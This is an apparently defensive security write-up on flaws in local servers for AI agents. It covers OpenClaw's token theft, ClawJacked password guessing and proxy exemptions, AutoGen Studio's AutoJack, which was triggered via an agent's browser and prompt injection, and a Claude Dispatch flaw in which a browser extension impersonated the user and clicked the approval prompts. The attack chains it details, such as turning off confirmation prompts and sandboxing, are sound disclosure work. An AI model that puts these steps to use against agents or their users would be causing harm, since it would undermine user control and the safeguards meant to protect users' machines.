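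According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3483* (2026), published on 23 July, the Python library also contained an old WebSocket connection method that accepted every handshake without checking the Host or Origin header, and developers had no setting to change this. Few servers were probably at risk, because the method was never part of the MCP specification and developers had to connect it by hand. Version 1.28.1 added the checks but left them off by default, so a server that uses the method is still vulnerable after the upgrade unless its developer turns them on. A scanner that only compares version numbers would report the problem as solved. Version 2 of the library removes the method.

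### What the MCP specification requires

The libraries' defaults were weaker than the protocol's rules. Anthropic's June 2025 revision of the specification already required servers using HTTP to validate the Origin header on all incoming connections, to prevent DNS rebinding. For more than five months afterward, a developer could build a server with an official library, accept its defaults and break the rule without knowing.

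This rule is stricter than the WebSocket standard, which only says that servers SHOULD check the origin. Anthropic's November 2025 revision made it more specific by requiring status 403 for an invalid origin. The revision of 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), keeps both requirements and sets out three rules in all:

- Servers MUST validate the Origin header, and MUST answer with status 403 if the header is present and invalid.
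- Servers that run locally SHOULD listen only on 127.0.0.1, not on every network address.
- Servers SHOULD authenticate all connections.

The condition "if the header is present" allows requests from clients outside the browser, which often send no Origin header. It also allows GET requests after rebinding, because browsers omit the header from those. The July 2026 revision narrows this gap by removing the GET connection. Clients now send every message as a POST, and browsers include an Origin header with POST requests. However, servers that still support older clients may keep the GET connection, and the three rules do not mention the Host header. A server author who wants full protection against rebinding also has to check that header.

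The official cause of the Inspector flaw was missing authentication, but authentication is still only a SHOULD. A server can therefore meet every absolute requirement in the list without requiring a token.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives more direct advice to developers of local servers. It lists DNS rebinding against a server left running on localhost as one of three ways an attacker could exploit a local server. Its first recommendation is to use stdio, so that only the client that started the server can talk to it. If a server has to use HTTP, it should require a token or use a connection with restricted access, such as a Unix domain socket, which programs open through the file system and web pages can't open. Stdio would not have protected Inspector, because its proxy accepted web requests and started stdio programs in response.

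### Browser prompts for local connections

Browser makers call their permission prompts for local connections Local Network Access. According to Chrome for Developers, Chrome classifies a connection by its IP address, so a request to `recipes.example` counts as local once that name resolves to 127.0.0.1. Only pages loaded over an encrypted connection may ask for permission. This hinders DNS rebinding, because the attacker's page normally has to use plain HTTP to match the local server, and Chrome should then block the request without asking the user.

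| Browser | Prompt for ordinary local requests | Prompt for WebSockets |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Version 142, October 2025 | Version 147, April 2026 |
| Firefox | Version 153, July 2026, for all desktop users | Version 154, August 2026 |
| Safari | None as of April 2026 | None as of April 2026 |

Firefox introduced its prompts in stages. They began in version 149 for people who had chosen Strict tracking protection, and a gradual release to everyone else started with version 151, according to Mozilla's *Control personal device and local network permissions in Firefox*. Mozilla's *153.0 Firefox Release* (2026) turned them on for all users on 21 July, though CyberInsider specifies that this meant desktop users. On 25 August, Mozilla's *154.0.1 Firefox Release* (2026) fixed a fault that made local connections fail without a prompt on some sites loaded over HTTP. Firefox therefore seems to let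 at least some unencrypted pages ask for permission, so a rebinding attack might get as far as a prompt there.

Safari had no equivalent in April 2026, according to Visualware, and WebKit's version was still a proposal in July. Safari did block unencrypted WebSockets to local servers from pages loaded over HTTPS. An attacker could avoid that restriction by serving the hostile page over plain HTTP, which rebinding normally requires anyway.

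Even in Chrome and Firefox, the prompt protects only users who refuse it. The software company QZ, whose printing program relies on local WebSockets, quotes Chrome's prompt as "Access other apps and services on this device", which covers far more than one program. A user who accepts so that a shipping website can print labels may also let that website's scripts, including any an attacker inserts, contact a coding agent on the same computer. Companies can also approve sites in advance, according to Chromium, and their employees then see no prompt for them.

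Chrome's prompts do not cover some connections. According to *Ready for Developer Testing* (Chromestatus, 2025), Chrome restricts WebSockets when a public website contacts a local or loopback address, or when a website on the local network contacts loopback. A page served from loopback is in neither group, so if a developer previews a website at `localhost` and it loads a compromised script, that script can try to reach an agent's server on another port without a prompt. In June 2025, Chrome's developers listed WebTransport and WebRTC as connections that the prompt also did not yet cover.

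The prompts also don't stop programs outside the browser, or other computers that can reach a server listening on every network address. OSV's entry for the Python library's WebSocket flaw describes browser prompts as an extra obstacle for an attacker but "not a substitute for server-side validation".

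## OpenClaw's gateway: token theft and password guessing from a web page

OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that became very popular in early 2026, had a local server that required a token or a password from its clients. But within a month, researchers published two ways for a web page to take control of it. In the first, OpenClaw's control page sent the token to an attacker. In the second, a hostile page guessed the password at more than 300 tries a second. Both attacks worked because the server accepted WebSocket connections from hostile pages.

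### What OpenClaw does

OpenClaw is open-source software that runs on the user's own machine and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Its creator, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, has called it a weekend project. According to *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a report by the internet-scanning company Censys, Steinberger first called it Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's Claude, then renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after Anthropic raised trademark concerns. By the end of that week it had become OpenClaw.

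OpenClaw went from 9,000 to more than 100,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub in five days, according to the Oasis Security white paper *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026). By late February it had over 200,000. Stars are closer to bookmarks than to installations. A post on GitHub's blog, *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (Cochran, 2026), called OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in the site's history. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and OpenClaw remained open source.

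When a user who is away from home sends a WhatsApp message asking for a file on their home computer, the message goes to the gateway, OpenClaw's central server. As *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes, the gateway puts together the chat history and the tools that the agent may use, then calls a language model. The agent can then run commands on the computer to find the file. Other devices can join the gateway as nodes, companion apps that let the agent use a phone's camera, for example, or run commands on a second computer.

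By default, the gateway listens for WebSocket connections on port 18789 of the loopback address. A client logs in with either a token, normally a long random string, or a password the user chose. The gateway then grants the client scopes, which are named permissions for different kinds of request. The gateway also holds the API keys for the model service and the chat accounts. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), a study of 470 security advisories, therefore warns that an attacker who compromises the gateway gains access to every component connected through it.

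### CVE-2026-25253: a control page that sent its token to an attacker

Users can manage the gateway through the Control UI, a web page for chatting with the agent and changing its settings. The page keeps the user's token in the browser. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), a post by the security company that found the flaw, traces how a link could make the page give the token away:

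1. The page read a gateway address from the link that opened it, and saved this address in its settings.
2. It connected to the new address as soon as it loaded, without asking the user.
3. It sent the stored token in its opening message to the new gateway.

An attacker could therefore write a link to the victim's control page that named the attacker's server as the gateway. A hostile website could open the link in a background window, so the victim didn't have to click it. The attacker's server then received the token. This worked against anyone who had logged in to the control page in that browser.

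If the victim's gateway was reachable from the internet, the attacker could now log in. But most users ran OpenClaw on loopback, where the attacker could not connect to it even with a valid token.

This obstacle did not stop an attacker, because the gateway did not check the page's origin, which the browser reported correctly. A script on the hostile page could therefore open a WebSocket from the victim's browser to port 18789 on the victim's machine and log in with the stolen token. The token that Anthropic added to Claude Code's extension in June 2025 works because a web page cannot obtain it, but OpenClaw's control page would send its token to any address given in a link.

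Once connected, the script still had to bypass OpenClaw's protections against dangerous commands. By default, OpenClaw required the user's confirmation before running them, and users could also choose to run the agent's shell tools in a container, a sandbox that separates them from the rest of the computer. However, a client could change both settings through the gateway, and the stolen token carried the scopes needed to do so, `operator.admin` and `operator.approvals`. In depthfirst's demonstration, the script switched off the confirmation prompts, set the gateway to run commands directly on the computer instead of in the container, and then sent a command. The command ran without confirmation, and the whole attack took milliseconds.

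Depthfirst describes these protections as a defence against threats from the agent, for instance when a malicious email misleads the model into running something harmful. They can work well for that purpose, but they could not protect the user from someone with the user's own rights. An everyday login should probably not have been enough to turn them off. Many websites ask for the password again before a logged-in user can change security settings. OpenClaw could have done the same, or given the control page a token with fewer scopes.

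### What the first patch changed

OpenClaw's maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, at the end of January 2026. The control page now asks the user to confirm a new gateway address before connecting to it. The advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-G8P2-7WF7-98MQ* (2026), describes no other change.

The patch stopped the silent theft, but a user who clicked "yes" could still send the token to an attacker. It also left the other two weaknesses in the chain largely in place. Four weeks later, the gateway still accepted connections from hostile pages that claimed to be certain types of client, and a client with administrator rights could still change the rules for approving commands. Updating does not cancel a token that an attacker already has, so depthfirst advised users who suspected a leak to replace their tokens.

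Two weeks later, the maintainers applied a stricter fix to a related flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) explains that the agent's tools could also supply a gateway address, which could make OpenClaw try to connect to other machines on a private network. Since version 2026.2.14, OpenClaw accepts such an address only if it is on loopback at the gateway's own port or matches the user's configured remote gateway, so the check does not depend on a person noticing that an address looks wrong.

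The token flaw has a CVSS 3.1 score of 8.8, based on the advisory's ratings. NVD's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) lists it under "Incorrect Resource Transfer Between Spheres", which fits the leaked token but not the missing origin check. A search of a vulnerability database for CWE-1385, the category for missing origin checks on WebSockets, would therefore not find it.

### ClawJacked: a password that a web page could guess

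The second flaw, known as ClawJacked (CVE-2026-32025), affected every version up to 2026.2.24 and did not require a stolen token. Luz, who found it, showed that a web page could guess a user's password because the gateway's rules had three exceptions.

The first was in the origin check. By late February the gateway checked the Origin header, but only for clients that identified themselves as the control page or the chat widget. The maintainers had considered the check unnecessary for the command-line program and the phone apps, since these don't run in a browser. But the gateway couldn't verify a client's type, so a script on a hostile page could identify itself as the command-line program and skip the check.

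The browser still sent an Origin header. Command-line programs normally don't, so the header was a good sign that the client's declared type was false.

The second exception concerned new devices. The user normally has to approve a device the first time it connects, but the gateway skipped this step for connections from the same machine, which it recognised by their network address. A script in the user's browser also connects from that machine, whatever website it came from, so the gateway silently paired the attacker's "device".

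The third was in the limit on password guesses. The gateway allowed ten attempts in 60 seconds and locked a client out for five minutes if it made more. But it did not count failures from loopback, so a script in the browser could keep guessing as long as the page stayed open. In Luz's tests, a script made more than 300 guesses a second, each with a complete new connection and a cryptographic signature.

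At that rate, trying a list of 10,000 common passwords takes about 33 seconds (10,000 ÷ 300). If the limit had applied, an attacker who made ten guesses at once and then waited out each five-minute lockout would have needed about 1,000 rounds, or nearly three and a half days. An attacker who made nine guesses a minute would have avoided the lockout and finished sooner.

| Passwords on the list | No limit, 300 guesses a second | Ten guesses, then a five-minute lockout | Nine guesses a minute |
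|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A third of a second | 45 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 10,000 | 33 seconds | 3.5 days | 18.5 hours |
| 100,000 | 5.6 minutes | 35 days | 7.7 days |

The limit would not have protected a user whose password was among the 100 most common. But the attack stops when the victim closes the web page, and few people leave the same page open for days.

Guessing a long random token is impractical. A token of 8 random bytes has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, so a script making 300 guesses a second would need nearly a billion years on average to find it. A token of 32 random bytes would take far longer. The advisory therefore lists password login as one of the conditions for the attack.

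Users could lose this advantage by choosing the token themselves. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a post for the security company Bitsight, Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a token. A script could try every character on an ordinary keyboard in about a third of a second.

Luz writes that a human-chosen password "does not stand a chance" at this speed. This is true of the common passwords that attackers keep in lists, but a good passphrase would have been safe. Some password guides recommend picking four words at random from a list of 7,776, and guessing those would take around 190,000 years on average.

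### What the attacker gained, and the February fix

A successful guess gave the attacker administrator access to the gateway. They could read every conversation with the agent, give it instructions, send messages through the user's chat accounts and run any commands that each connected device's rules allowed. They could also schedule tasks that would keep running later. The gateway removed secrets such as API keys from the configuration it sent to clients, so the attacker could not read them there. Chrome would not have warned the user, because its permission prompt did not yet cover WebSockets.

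The OpenClaw team rated the flaw high severity. OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), which reproduces the project's advisory, lists 7.5 (high) under CVSS 3.1 but only 5.7 (medium) under CVSS 4. The CVSS 4 score looks too low because it includes no loss of confidentiality on the gateway, although the attacker could read the user's chats. It also treats the attack as needing no action from the user, although the victim must open a hostile page, according to the advisory.

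The maintainers released a fix in version 2026.2.25 less than 24 hours after Luz's report, which is very fast for a project run largely by volunteers. It changed all three rules:

- The gateway checks the origin of clients that connect directly from a browser, whatever type they claim to be.
- It counts failed passwords from browser clients even when they connect over loopback.
- It no longer pairs browser clients silently, except for the control page.

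This repaired the server, whereas the January patch had mainly repaired the page. The new guessing limit seems to cover only browsers, so other users of a shared computer might still be able to guess passwords without a limit. MITRE's *CVE-2026-32025* includes a 20 March assessment by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that lists no exploitation of the flaw.

### Why a proxy makes every visitor look local

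The assumption that loopback connections come from the user also fails when OpenClaw runs behind a reverse proxy, a server that receives requests from the internet and passes them to another program. If the proxy and the gateway are on the same machine, proxied requests reach the gateway from 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, wherever the visitor is.

| Client | Address of the connection | Origin header |
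|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's command-line program | 127.0.0.1 | Normally none |
| A hostile page in the user's browser | 127.0.0.1 | The hostile site's origin |
| A stranger who connects through a proxy on the same machine | 127.0.0.1 | Whatever the stranger's software sends |

Cruz explains that many users wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere, so they rented a cloud server and opened OpenClaw to the internet. When they visited the control page over unencrypted HTTP, they got an error, because on such pages browsers block the functions OpenClaw uses to identify a device. The error message recommended using an encrypted connection or opening the page on the server itself, but it also named a setting that would turn off the device check. Some users chose that setting, and others put a reverse proxy in front of the gateway so that their connection would count as local.

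The second solution could leave the gateway with no login at all. Until the end of January, OpenClaw also let users deliberately switch authentication off. The first release under the OpenClaw name removed this option, but Cruz found people were still installing the Moltbot version in early February. The University of Hong Kong's *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable* had already warned the university's users about more than 900 Clawdbot gateways without authentication.

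In the standard safe setup, the proxy adds the visitor's real address to a forwarding header, and the server accepts this header only from proxies that its owner has listed. The server also has to read the header carefully, because a visitor can send one that already contains false entries. If a visitor at 198.51.100.7 puts 127.0.0.1 in the header and the proxy adds the real address after it, a server that reads the first entry will treat the visitor as local. It would find the real address by starting from the end, where its own proxy wrote. GitLab's *CVE-2026-35656* (2026), published on 26 March, reports a similar flaw in OpenClaw. The gateway could accept false loopback entries as the client's address, which weakened both its login checks and its limit on guesses.

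### CVE-2026-32302 and the exemption for proxies

Companies often use a proxy that also handles logins. An employee logs in to the proxy once, and the proxy then passes the employee's identity to the gateway. OpenClaw's documentation calls this trusted-proxy mode and warns that the proxy becomes entirely responsible for authentication.

The February fix for ClawJacked exempted connections from trusted proxies so that installations using them would keep working. According to OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026), the gateway skipped its origin check in trusted-proxy mode if a request arrived with proxy headers. This was unsafe because such a request could still come from any page open in a browser.

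If an employee who is logged in to the company's proxy visits a hostile website, a script on the site can open a WebSocket to the proxy's address. If the browser attaches the employee's login cookie, the proxy authenticates the request as the employee's and forwards it to the gateway, which gives the script the employee's access. In testing, a page from an untrusted origin obtained the `operator.admin` scope and read sensitive configuration.

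The proxy had identified the right person, so only an origin check could have stopped the page. The flaw, CVE-2026-32302, scores 8.1. The maintainers fixed it in version 2026.3.11 by checking the origin of every WebSocket connection from a browser, with or without proxy headers. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-32302*, the US agency had recorded no exploitation as of 13 March.

The fix covered WebSockets but not ordinary web requests to the same gateway. Corgea's *OpenClaw* describes the corresponding flaw in those requests. The maintainers fixed it in version 2026.3.31 and called it real but narrow, since it affected only installations where a proxy identified users from their browsers.

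The maintainers added origin checks in three releases between late February and the end of March, each time for connections that the previous fix had not covered. A single check on every browser request, before the gateway considered the client's type, address or proxy, would probably have prevented these gaps. The maintainers could then have added exceptions one by one for clients that needed them.

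### How many gateways were open to the internet

Several companies scanned the internet for OpenClaw gateways in early 2026 and got very different totals. They counted at different times and in different ways. Some added up several days of scans, while others counted the gateways online on a single day.

| Date (2026) | Gateways found | Scanner | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 27 January | Almost 1,000 in total | Bitsight | General scans of many ports |
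| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Search for control pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" |
| 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 in total | Bitsight | Daily scans of port 18789 |
| February | 40,214, later more than 135,000 | SecurityScorecard | Began with a search for page titles |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Censys | Search for signs of the software on port 18789 and three nearby ports |

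The February figures come from the security company SecurityScorecard. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the 40,214 gateways used only 28,663 internet addresses, so the gateway count does not measure the number of machines or users. The higher figure appears in *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*.

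CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) compares this peak with the March count and concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks. Some fall is plausible after so many warnings, but its size is uncertain because the two numbers come from different companies. The March search also covered only four ports. A gateway moved behind a proxy on the usual web port would have disappeared from the count while remaining open to the internet, possibly with weaker protection than before.

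*ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 gateways on the internet in late March, about eight times what Censys found in the same period. The Censys figure is easier to rely on because the exact search is public and others can repeat it.

These totals include gateways that would reject commands from a stranger. Censys found in January that most still required a token. But SecurityScorecard judged 63% of the installations it saw to be vulnerable, and Techzine reported that most were running versions older than 2026.1.29. An attacker could have used the January link trick to steal the tokens for those older gateways and log in directly.

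Techzine also repeats SecurityScorecard's statement that OpenClaw listens on every network address by default. This is probably wrong as a general description, since OpenClaw's own advisory, Censys and Luz all give loopback as the default. *ASTELD* attributes the exposed gateways to misconfigured containers, cloud installations and deliberate choices by users.

Attackers were looking for the gateways too. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy on port 18789 and recorded the first probes within minutes. Some visitors tried to mislead the agent with malicious text, but the more skilled ones ignored the model and attacked the gateway's WebSocket interface directly. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which also runs decoy servers, logged 52 requests that mentioned OpenClaw or other AI services between 10 March and 13 April. According to CyberDesserts, the monitoring company GreyNoise saw 9,993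 addresses scanning port 18789 on 31 March and classed about a third of them as malicious. Other software also uses that port, so some of the scanners may not have been looking for OpenClaw.

### The gateway's security by late 2026

The project received security reports faster than a small team could read them. Steinberger counts 1,309 advisories between 10 January and 30 April in a post on OpenClaw's website. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. They published 14 of the 109 reports marked critical. He says the number of new reports later fell significantly, and he lists fixes for login errors, sandbox escapes and a flaw that could give a client wider scopes when it reconnected.

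Steinberger dismisses the complaint that "if I already have the token I can do bad things". He has a point, since OpenClaw's design assumes one trusted person per agent and the token is supposed to identify that person. A report that only shows the owner using their own access doesn't demonstrate a flaw. But the January attack showed that the token's powers still matter, because once someone else had the token, no further check kept them from accessing the computer.

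ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of a Register article from 31 August, says that version 2.0 added shared sessions in which several people can work with one agent. Version 2.0 also added a new sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default. Steinberger advises groups to give people who don't trust each other separate agents and to turn on sandboxing, so a team that accepts the defaults would not be following his advice.

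The security firm Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw as part of an OpenAI programme. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed flaws, two of high severity and none critical. Several involved permissions that OpenClaw checked at the start of a task but did not apply correctly later. For example, an agent might continue a long job after the user had withdrawn its access. These mistakes are subtler than a missing origin check, which suggests that the most obvious gaps had been closed by the time of the audit. The maintainers fixed the flaws that needed action in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33.

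Access remained the most common problem in users' own reports. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), published in October, identified 521 weaknesses in 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw. About 35% concerned access, such as exposed interfaces and overly broad permissions. People mostly write such posts when something has gone wrong or worries them, so the figure reflects what users complain about rather than how often a typical installation has these faults.

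In September, a new flaw again involved a client that did not properly check which gateway it was connecting to. OpenClaw's iPhone app can save a record of a gateway's encryption certificate, called a pin, to detect impostors. OffSeq's notice on CVE-2026-100551 (2026) reports that the app's control page ignored these pins. Version 2026.8.11 fixed this, and by October OpenClaw had reached *v2026.10.1*.

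## AutoGen Studio: an origin check without authentication

In June 2026, Microsoft published an attack called AutoJack on its own tool AutoGen Studio. A web page opened by an AI agent could start any program on the developer's computer. AutoGen Studio had a list of permitted origins and a login system, but the login system did not check the one connection that could start programs. Microsoft's explanation of how the page got past the list of origins conflicts with the way browsers work, so that part of the attack is less clear.

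### How the attack worked

AutoGen is Microsoft Research's framework for building systems of several agents, and AutoGen Studio is a web interface for it where developers put agents together, give them tools and try them out. The project's README, *AutoGen Studio*, describes it as a research prototype and tells people building a real product to add their own security features.

Like MCP Inspector, AutoGen Studio could start an MCP server as a program on the same computer. It did this through a WebSocket on loopback, which had three weaknesses:

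1. **Origin.** Microsoft writes that the socket accepted only two origins, `http://127.0.0.1` and `http://localhost`, and that a page in a local agent's browser could meet this condition.
2. **Login.** The socket didn't require a login, even if the developer had turned login on for the rest of the tool.
3. **Command.** The server read a command from the address of the WebSocket connection and ran it. It didn't check that the command was for an MCP server, so any program would do.

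For the demonstration, the researchers built a small agent called Web Content Summarizer, which opens a web address from the user in a headless browser (one without a visible window) and summarises the page. When the agent opened the researchers' hostile page, the page's script connected to AutoGen Studio and sent a command. Within seconds, AutoGen Studio started the Windows calculator on the developer's desktop, so the calculator ran with the rights of the developer's account.

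An attacker would first have to get the agent to open the page. They could send the user a link to summarise, or leave a comment on a news site with instructions that the agent might follow, which is called prompt injection. Microsoft sells a filter for such instructions and says the filter could catch this first step but not the script that runs afterwards. If the user asks for a summary of the page, there may be no malicious instruction to catch. The browser runs the script as soon as the page loads, so the attack can work without the language model making a mistake.

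### Why turning on login did not help

AutoGen Studio checked logins in middleware, code that runs before the server passes a request to the function that handles it. The middleware skipped this check for every request whose path began with `/api/ws` or `/api/mcp`. The developers expected the functions behind those paths to do their own checks, but the MCP function never did. Microsoft lists how this affected each login setting.

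| Login setting | Ordinary interface protected? | MCP WebSocket protected? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| GitHub | Yes | No |
| Microsoft account (`msal`) | Yes | No |
| Firebase, Google's login service | Yes | No |

A developer who turned on login would have seen the login page and had good reason to think the whole tool was protected. According to Microsoft's documentation for the login feature, all endpoints except those for logging in would require authentication, and WebSocket connections would need a token in their address.

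The exemption had a technical reason. Scripts can't add a login header to a WebSocket handshake, so the server needs another way to identify the user, according to *WebSocket Authentication*, a guide on websocket.org. Microsoft adds that this kind of middleware can't check WebSocket handshakes in the same way as ordinary requests. Leaving the check to each handler can work, but every new handler then accepts unauthenticated connections until its author adds the check.

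OpenClaw's maintainers made a similar mistake when they exempted connections from trusted proxies. In both projects, developers made a reasonable exception for one kind of connection and relied on another part of the system to do the check they had skipped.

It is safer to require a login on every path and list the few public ones by name. Agno, a framework for building agents, moved to a single authentication layer for ordinary requests, MCP and WebSockets in July 2026. According to Agno's *Authenticate every transport through one layer* (2026), the purpose was to stop the rules for different connections from drifting apart. Developers can also catch a forgotten check with an automatic test:

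```
public_routes = the login page and other routes meant for everyone

for every route on the server, including WebSockets:
    try to connect without logging in
    if the server accepts and the route is not in public_routes:
        fail the test
```

The test has to get its list of routes from the running server, because developers who keep the list by hand can forget to add a new route, just as they can forget the login check.

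### Would the agent's page pass an origin check?

Microsoft attributes the first weakness to the agent's browser running on the developer's machine, so that anything it loads "inherits the localhost identity". The connection's network address would be 127.0.0.1, but the Origin header identifies the origin of the page whose script is connecting, regardless of where the browser runs or whether a person or an agent is using it.

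An error message in a LangChain forum thread, *LangGraph CLI cors issue*, shows a page on `https://smith.langchain.com` trying to contact a server at 127.0.0.1, on the user's computer. Although the server was local, the browser reported the public website as the origin. This was an ordinary HTTP request, but browsers also report the page's origin when it opens a WebSocket.

A page from `http://attacker.example` should therefore fail the check in an agent's browser, as Microsoft says it would in a person's, so something else must have let the connection through.

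AutoGen Studio's own page normally has the origin `http://localhost:8081`, but neither entry on the list of allowed origins includes a port. If the server had compared whole origins, as it should, it would have refused its own page. Unless Microsoft shortened the list for publication, the server either compared origins loosely or never applied the list to this socket. Such lists are often part of a server's CORS settings, which don't cover WebSockets.

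| Possible explanation | Evidence | Could an outside website have used it? |
|---|---|---|
| The server didn't apply the list to the socket | The handler code that Microsoft quotes has no origin check, and Microsoft classifies the weakness as "Missing Origin Validation" | Yes |
| The check ignored ports, and the test page was on the same machine | The entries have no port, and Microsoft calls the demonstration a "controlled local proof of concept" | Not from an ordinary address |
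| A program outside the browser set the header | Microsoft also mentions agents that run code, which can send any origin they like | Only by getting the agent to run code |

The third explanation doesn't fit the demonstration, in which a script in a browser opened the connection. The first fits best, but the published evidence doesn't confirm it. Microsoft's description gives the hostile page an outside address, but that address may only be a placeholder. A researcher could test this by running a version from before the fix and connecting to it from a page on another computer.

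If the server never applied the list, the attack didn't need an agent. Any website open in the developer's own browser could have started programs through AutoGen Studio, much as a website could give orders to Cline's agent. If the server did apply the list and the test page was local, the same attack from an outside website would have failed. Either way, the attack doesn't show that origin checks are useless against an agent's browser, because an exact comparison of origins would have stopped a page from an outside site there too.

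An agent's browser makes some attacks easier. An attacker who can influence what the agent reads can send it to a page of their choice, possibly while the developer is away. Chrome's permission prompt for local connections is also less useful, because a headless browser has no window to show it in and there may be nobody watching.

### The fix

The maintainers fixed the flaw on 11 March 2026, three months before Microsoft published the attack. In commit b047730, they split the process of starting an MCP server into two steps:

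1. The page sends the command in an ordinary web request, and the server stores it under a random session identifier.
2. The page opens a WebSocket with that identifier. The server looks up the stored command, removes it from the list of waiting sessions and starts the program. If it doesn't recognise the identifier, it closes the connection.

They also removed `/api/mcp` from the paths the middleware skips, so requests to the MCP part of the server now go through the normal login check.

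Moving the command into an ordinary request makes that check easier to apply, since the middleware can require a login before the server stores anything. It should also help developers who leave login off. The same-origin policy stops a hostile page from reading the server's reply, so the page can't get the identifier if the server creates it and returns it in that reply. But DNS rebinding could get around this, and a program outside the browser could complete both steps, so developers still need to turn login on.

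None of the changes Microsoft lists affects the origin check. If the old server never applied its list of allowed origins to the socket, the new one may not either. Microsoft also doesn't mention any limit on which programs the server can start, although it recommends an allowlist (a list of permitted programs) to people who build similar tools. Many MCP servers run through general-purpose programs such as Python, and if an allowlist permits Python with any arguments, an attacker can use it to run almost anything.

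### Who was exposed

Microsoft says the vulnerable code was never in a release on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which most people install Python software. Its researchers downloaded the current stable release, version 0.4.2.2, and found no trace of the MCP socket in any of its 55 Python files.

The Hacker News (2026) downloaded two other builds from PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found the socket in both. It confirmed that the server took a command from the request without authenticating the caller. Both builds are pre-releases, test versions that the standard installer ignores unless the user asks for them.

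Microsoft is therefore right about the stable release but wrong about PyPI as a whole. Its post is inconsistent on this point. Microsoft first says the faulty login code, which mentions the path `/api/mcp`, comes from "the version on PyPI", but later reports that a search of the stable release for that path found nothing. The researchers may have copied the code from a pre-release.

| How the developer installed AutoGen Studio | Exposed? |
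|---|---|
| Normal installation from PyPI (0.4.2.2) | No |
| Pre-release 0.4.3.dev1 or 0.4.3.dev2 | Yes |
| Built from the main GitHub branch after the MCP socket arrived and before 11 March 2026 | Yes |
| Built from the main GitHub branch with commit b047730 or later | No |

The second pre-release came out on 23 July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *autogenstudio*, a page of download statistics, so the vulnerable code was public for more than seven months before the fix. Few people seem to have installed it from PyPI. In the three months that the page covers, neither pre-release was among the eight most downloaded versions, and the eighth had about 1,700 downloads. That figure includes automated downloads, so the number of developers who installed either pre-release was probably much smaller. The statistics don't cover people who built the tool from GitHub.

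Those people can't tell from the version number whether they have the fix. The maintainers set the number in the source code to 0.7.2 in August 2025 and had not changed it when they fixed the flaw in March. A copy labelled 0.7.2 may be vulnerable or safe, depending on when they downloaded it, so they need to check for the commit that fixed the flaw.

In June 2026, PyPI still had no build with the fix, and the maintainers had not withdrawn the two pre-releases. Anyone using one had to switch to the code on GitHub or go back to the stable release, which lacks the MCP feature. A new release may not be a priority, since Microsoft now promotes a newer product, Microsoft Agent Framework, in AutoGen's README. Microsoft reported no real-world attacks.

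### What an origin check cannot establish

An origin check can't identify a program outside the browser, and *WebSocket Security*, a guide from the hosting company Heroku, warns that such programs can easily open WebSocket connections. An agent that can run code may not need to forge the Origin header. According to the Model Context Protocol's documentation, the origin check in the official TypeScript library accepts requests without one.

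A secret token would stop that agent only if the agent couldn't read it. An agent running under the developer's account can normally open a token file like the one Claude Code's extension uses.

The origin also doesn't show whether the user wanted the request. Weizman describes an example in *ThisBash Escape*, a post of 4 November 2026 for the company Forever Security. The post explains how a browser extension could run commands on the user's computer through a flaw in Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone or browser to the Claude Desktop app.

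Dispatch was available to anyone logged in at claude.ai. An extension with permission to control that site could type instructions into the page and click its buttons, and the desktop agent would receive the instructions as if the user had written them. In the demonstration, the extension sent four prepared messages and clicked "Allow" whenever Claude asked for approval. Claude hesitated to install an unfamiliar software package, so one of the messages, written as if by the user, reassured it. Claude then installed the package, which opened the calculator.

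The request came from the right website and from a user with a valid login, so neither an origin check nor authentication would have stopped it. Claude's approval questions didn't help either, because they appeared on the page that the extension controlled. The command could also run on a different computer from the one with the extension. If an employee used a personal Claude account on a work laptop, a malicious extension on their home computer could reach the laptop.

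The attacker first has to get the extension into the victim's browser, with access to claude.ai. That is already a serious breach, since the extension could read their chats. But people who allow an extension to change a website don't expect it to run programs on their computer, let alone on another computer.

One solution would be to ask for approval on the computer that will run the command, in a window that the browser can't control. This would be inconvenient for people who use Dispatch because they are away from that computer. Approval in a phone app might suit them better, as long as a web page couldn't give that approval instead.

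Weizman reported the flaw on 14 May 2026. Anthropic accepted the report as valid and decided to retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. Weizman argues that this does not fix the underlying problem, because Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions also let a web page direct an agent on the user's machine.

### Keeping browsing agents away from local services

Since a server can't always tell who is behind a request, Microsoft recommends separating agents that browse the web from the developer's own account and tools. It suggests using a different user account, a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). These options don't all protect equally well against an attack like AutoJack.

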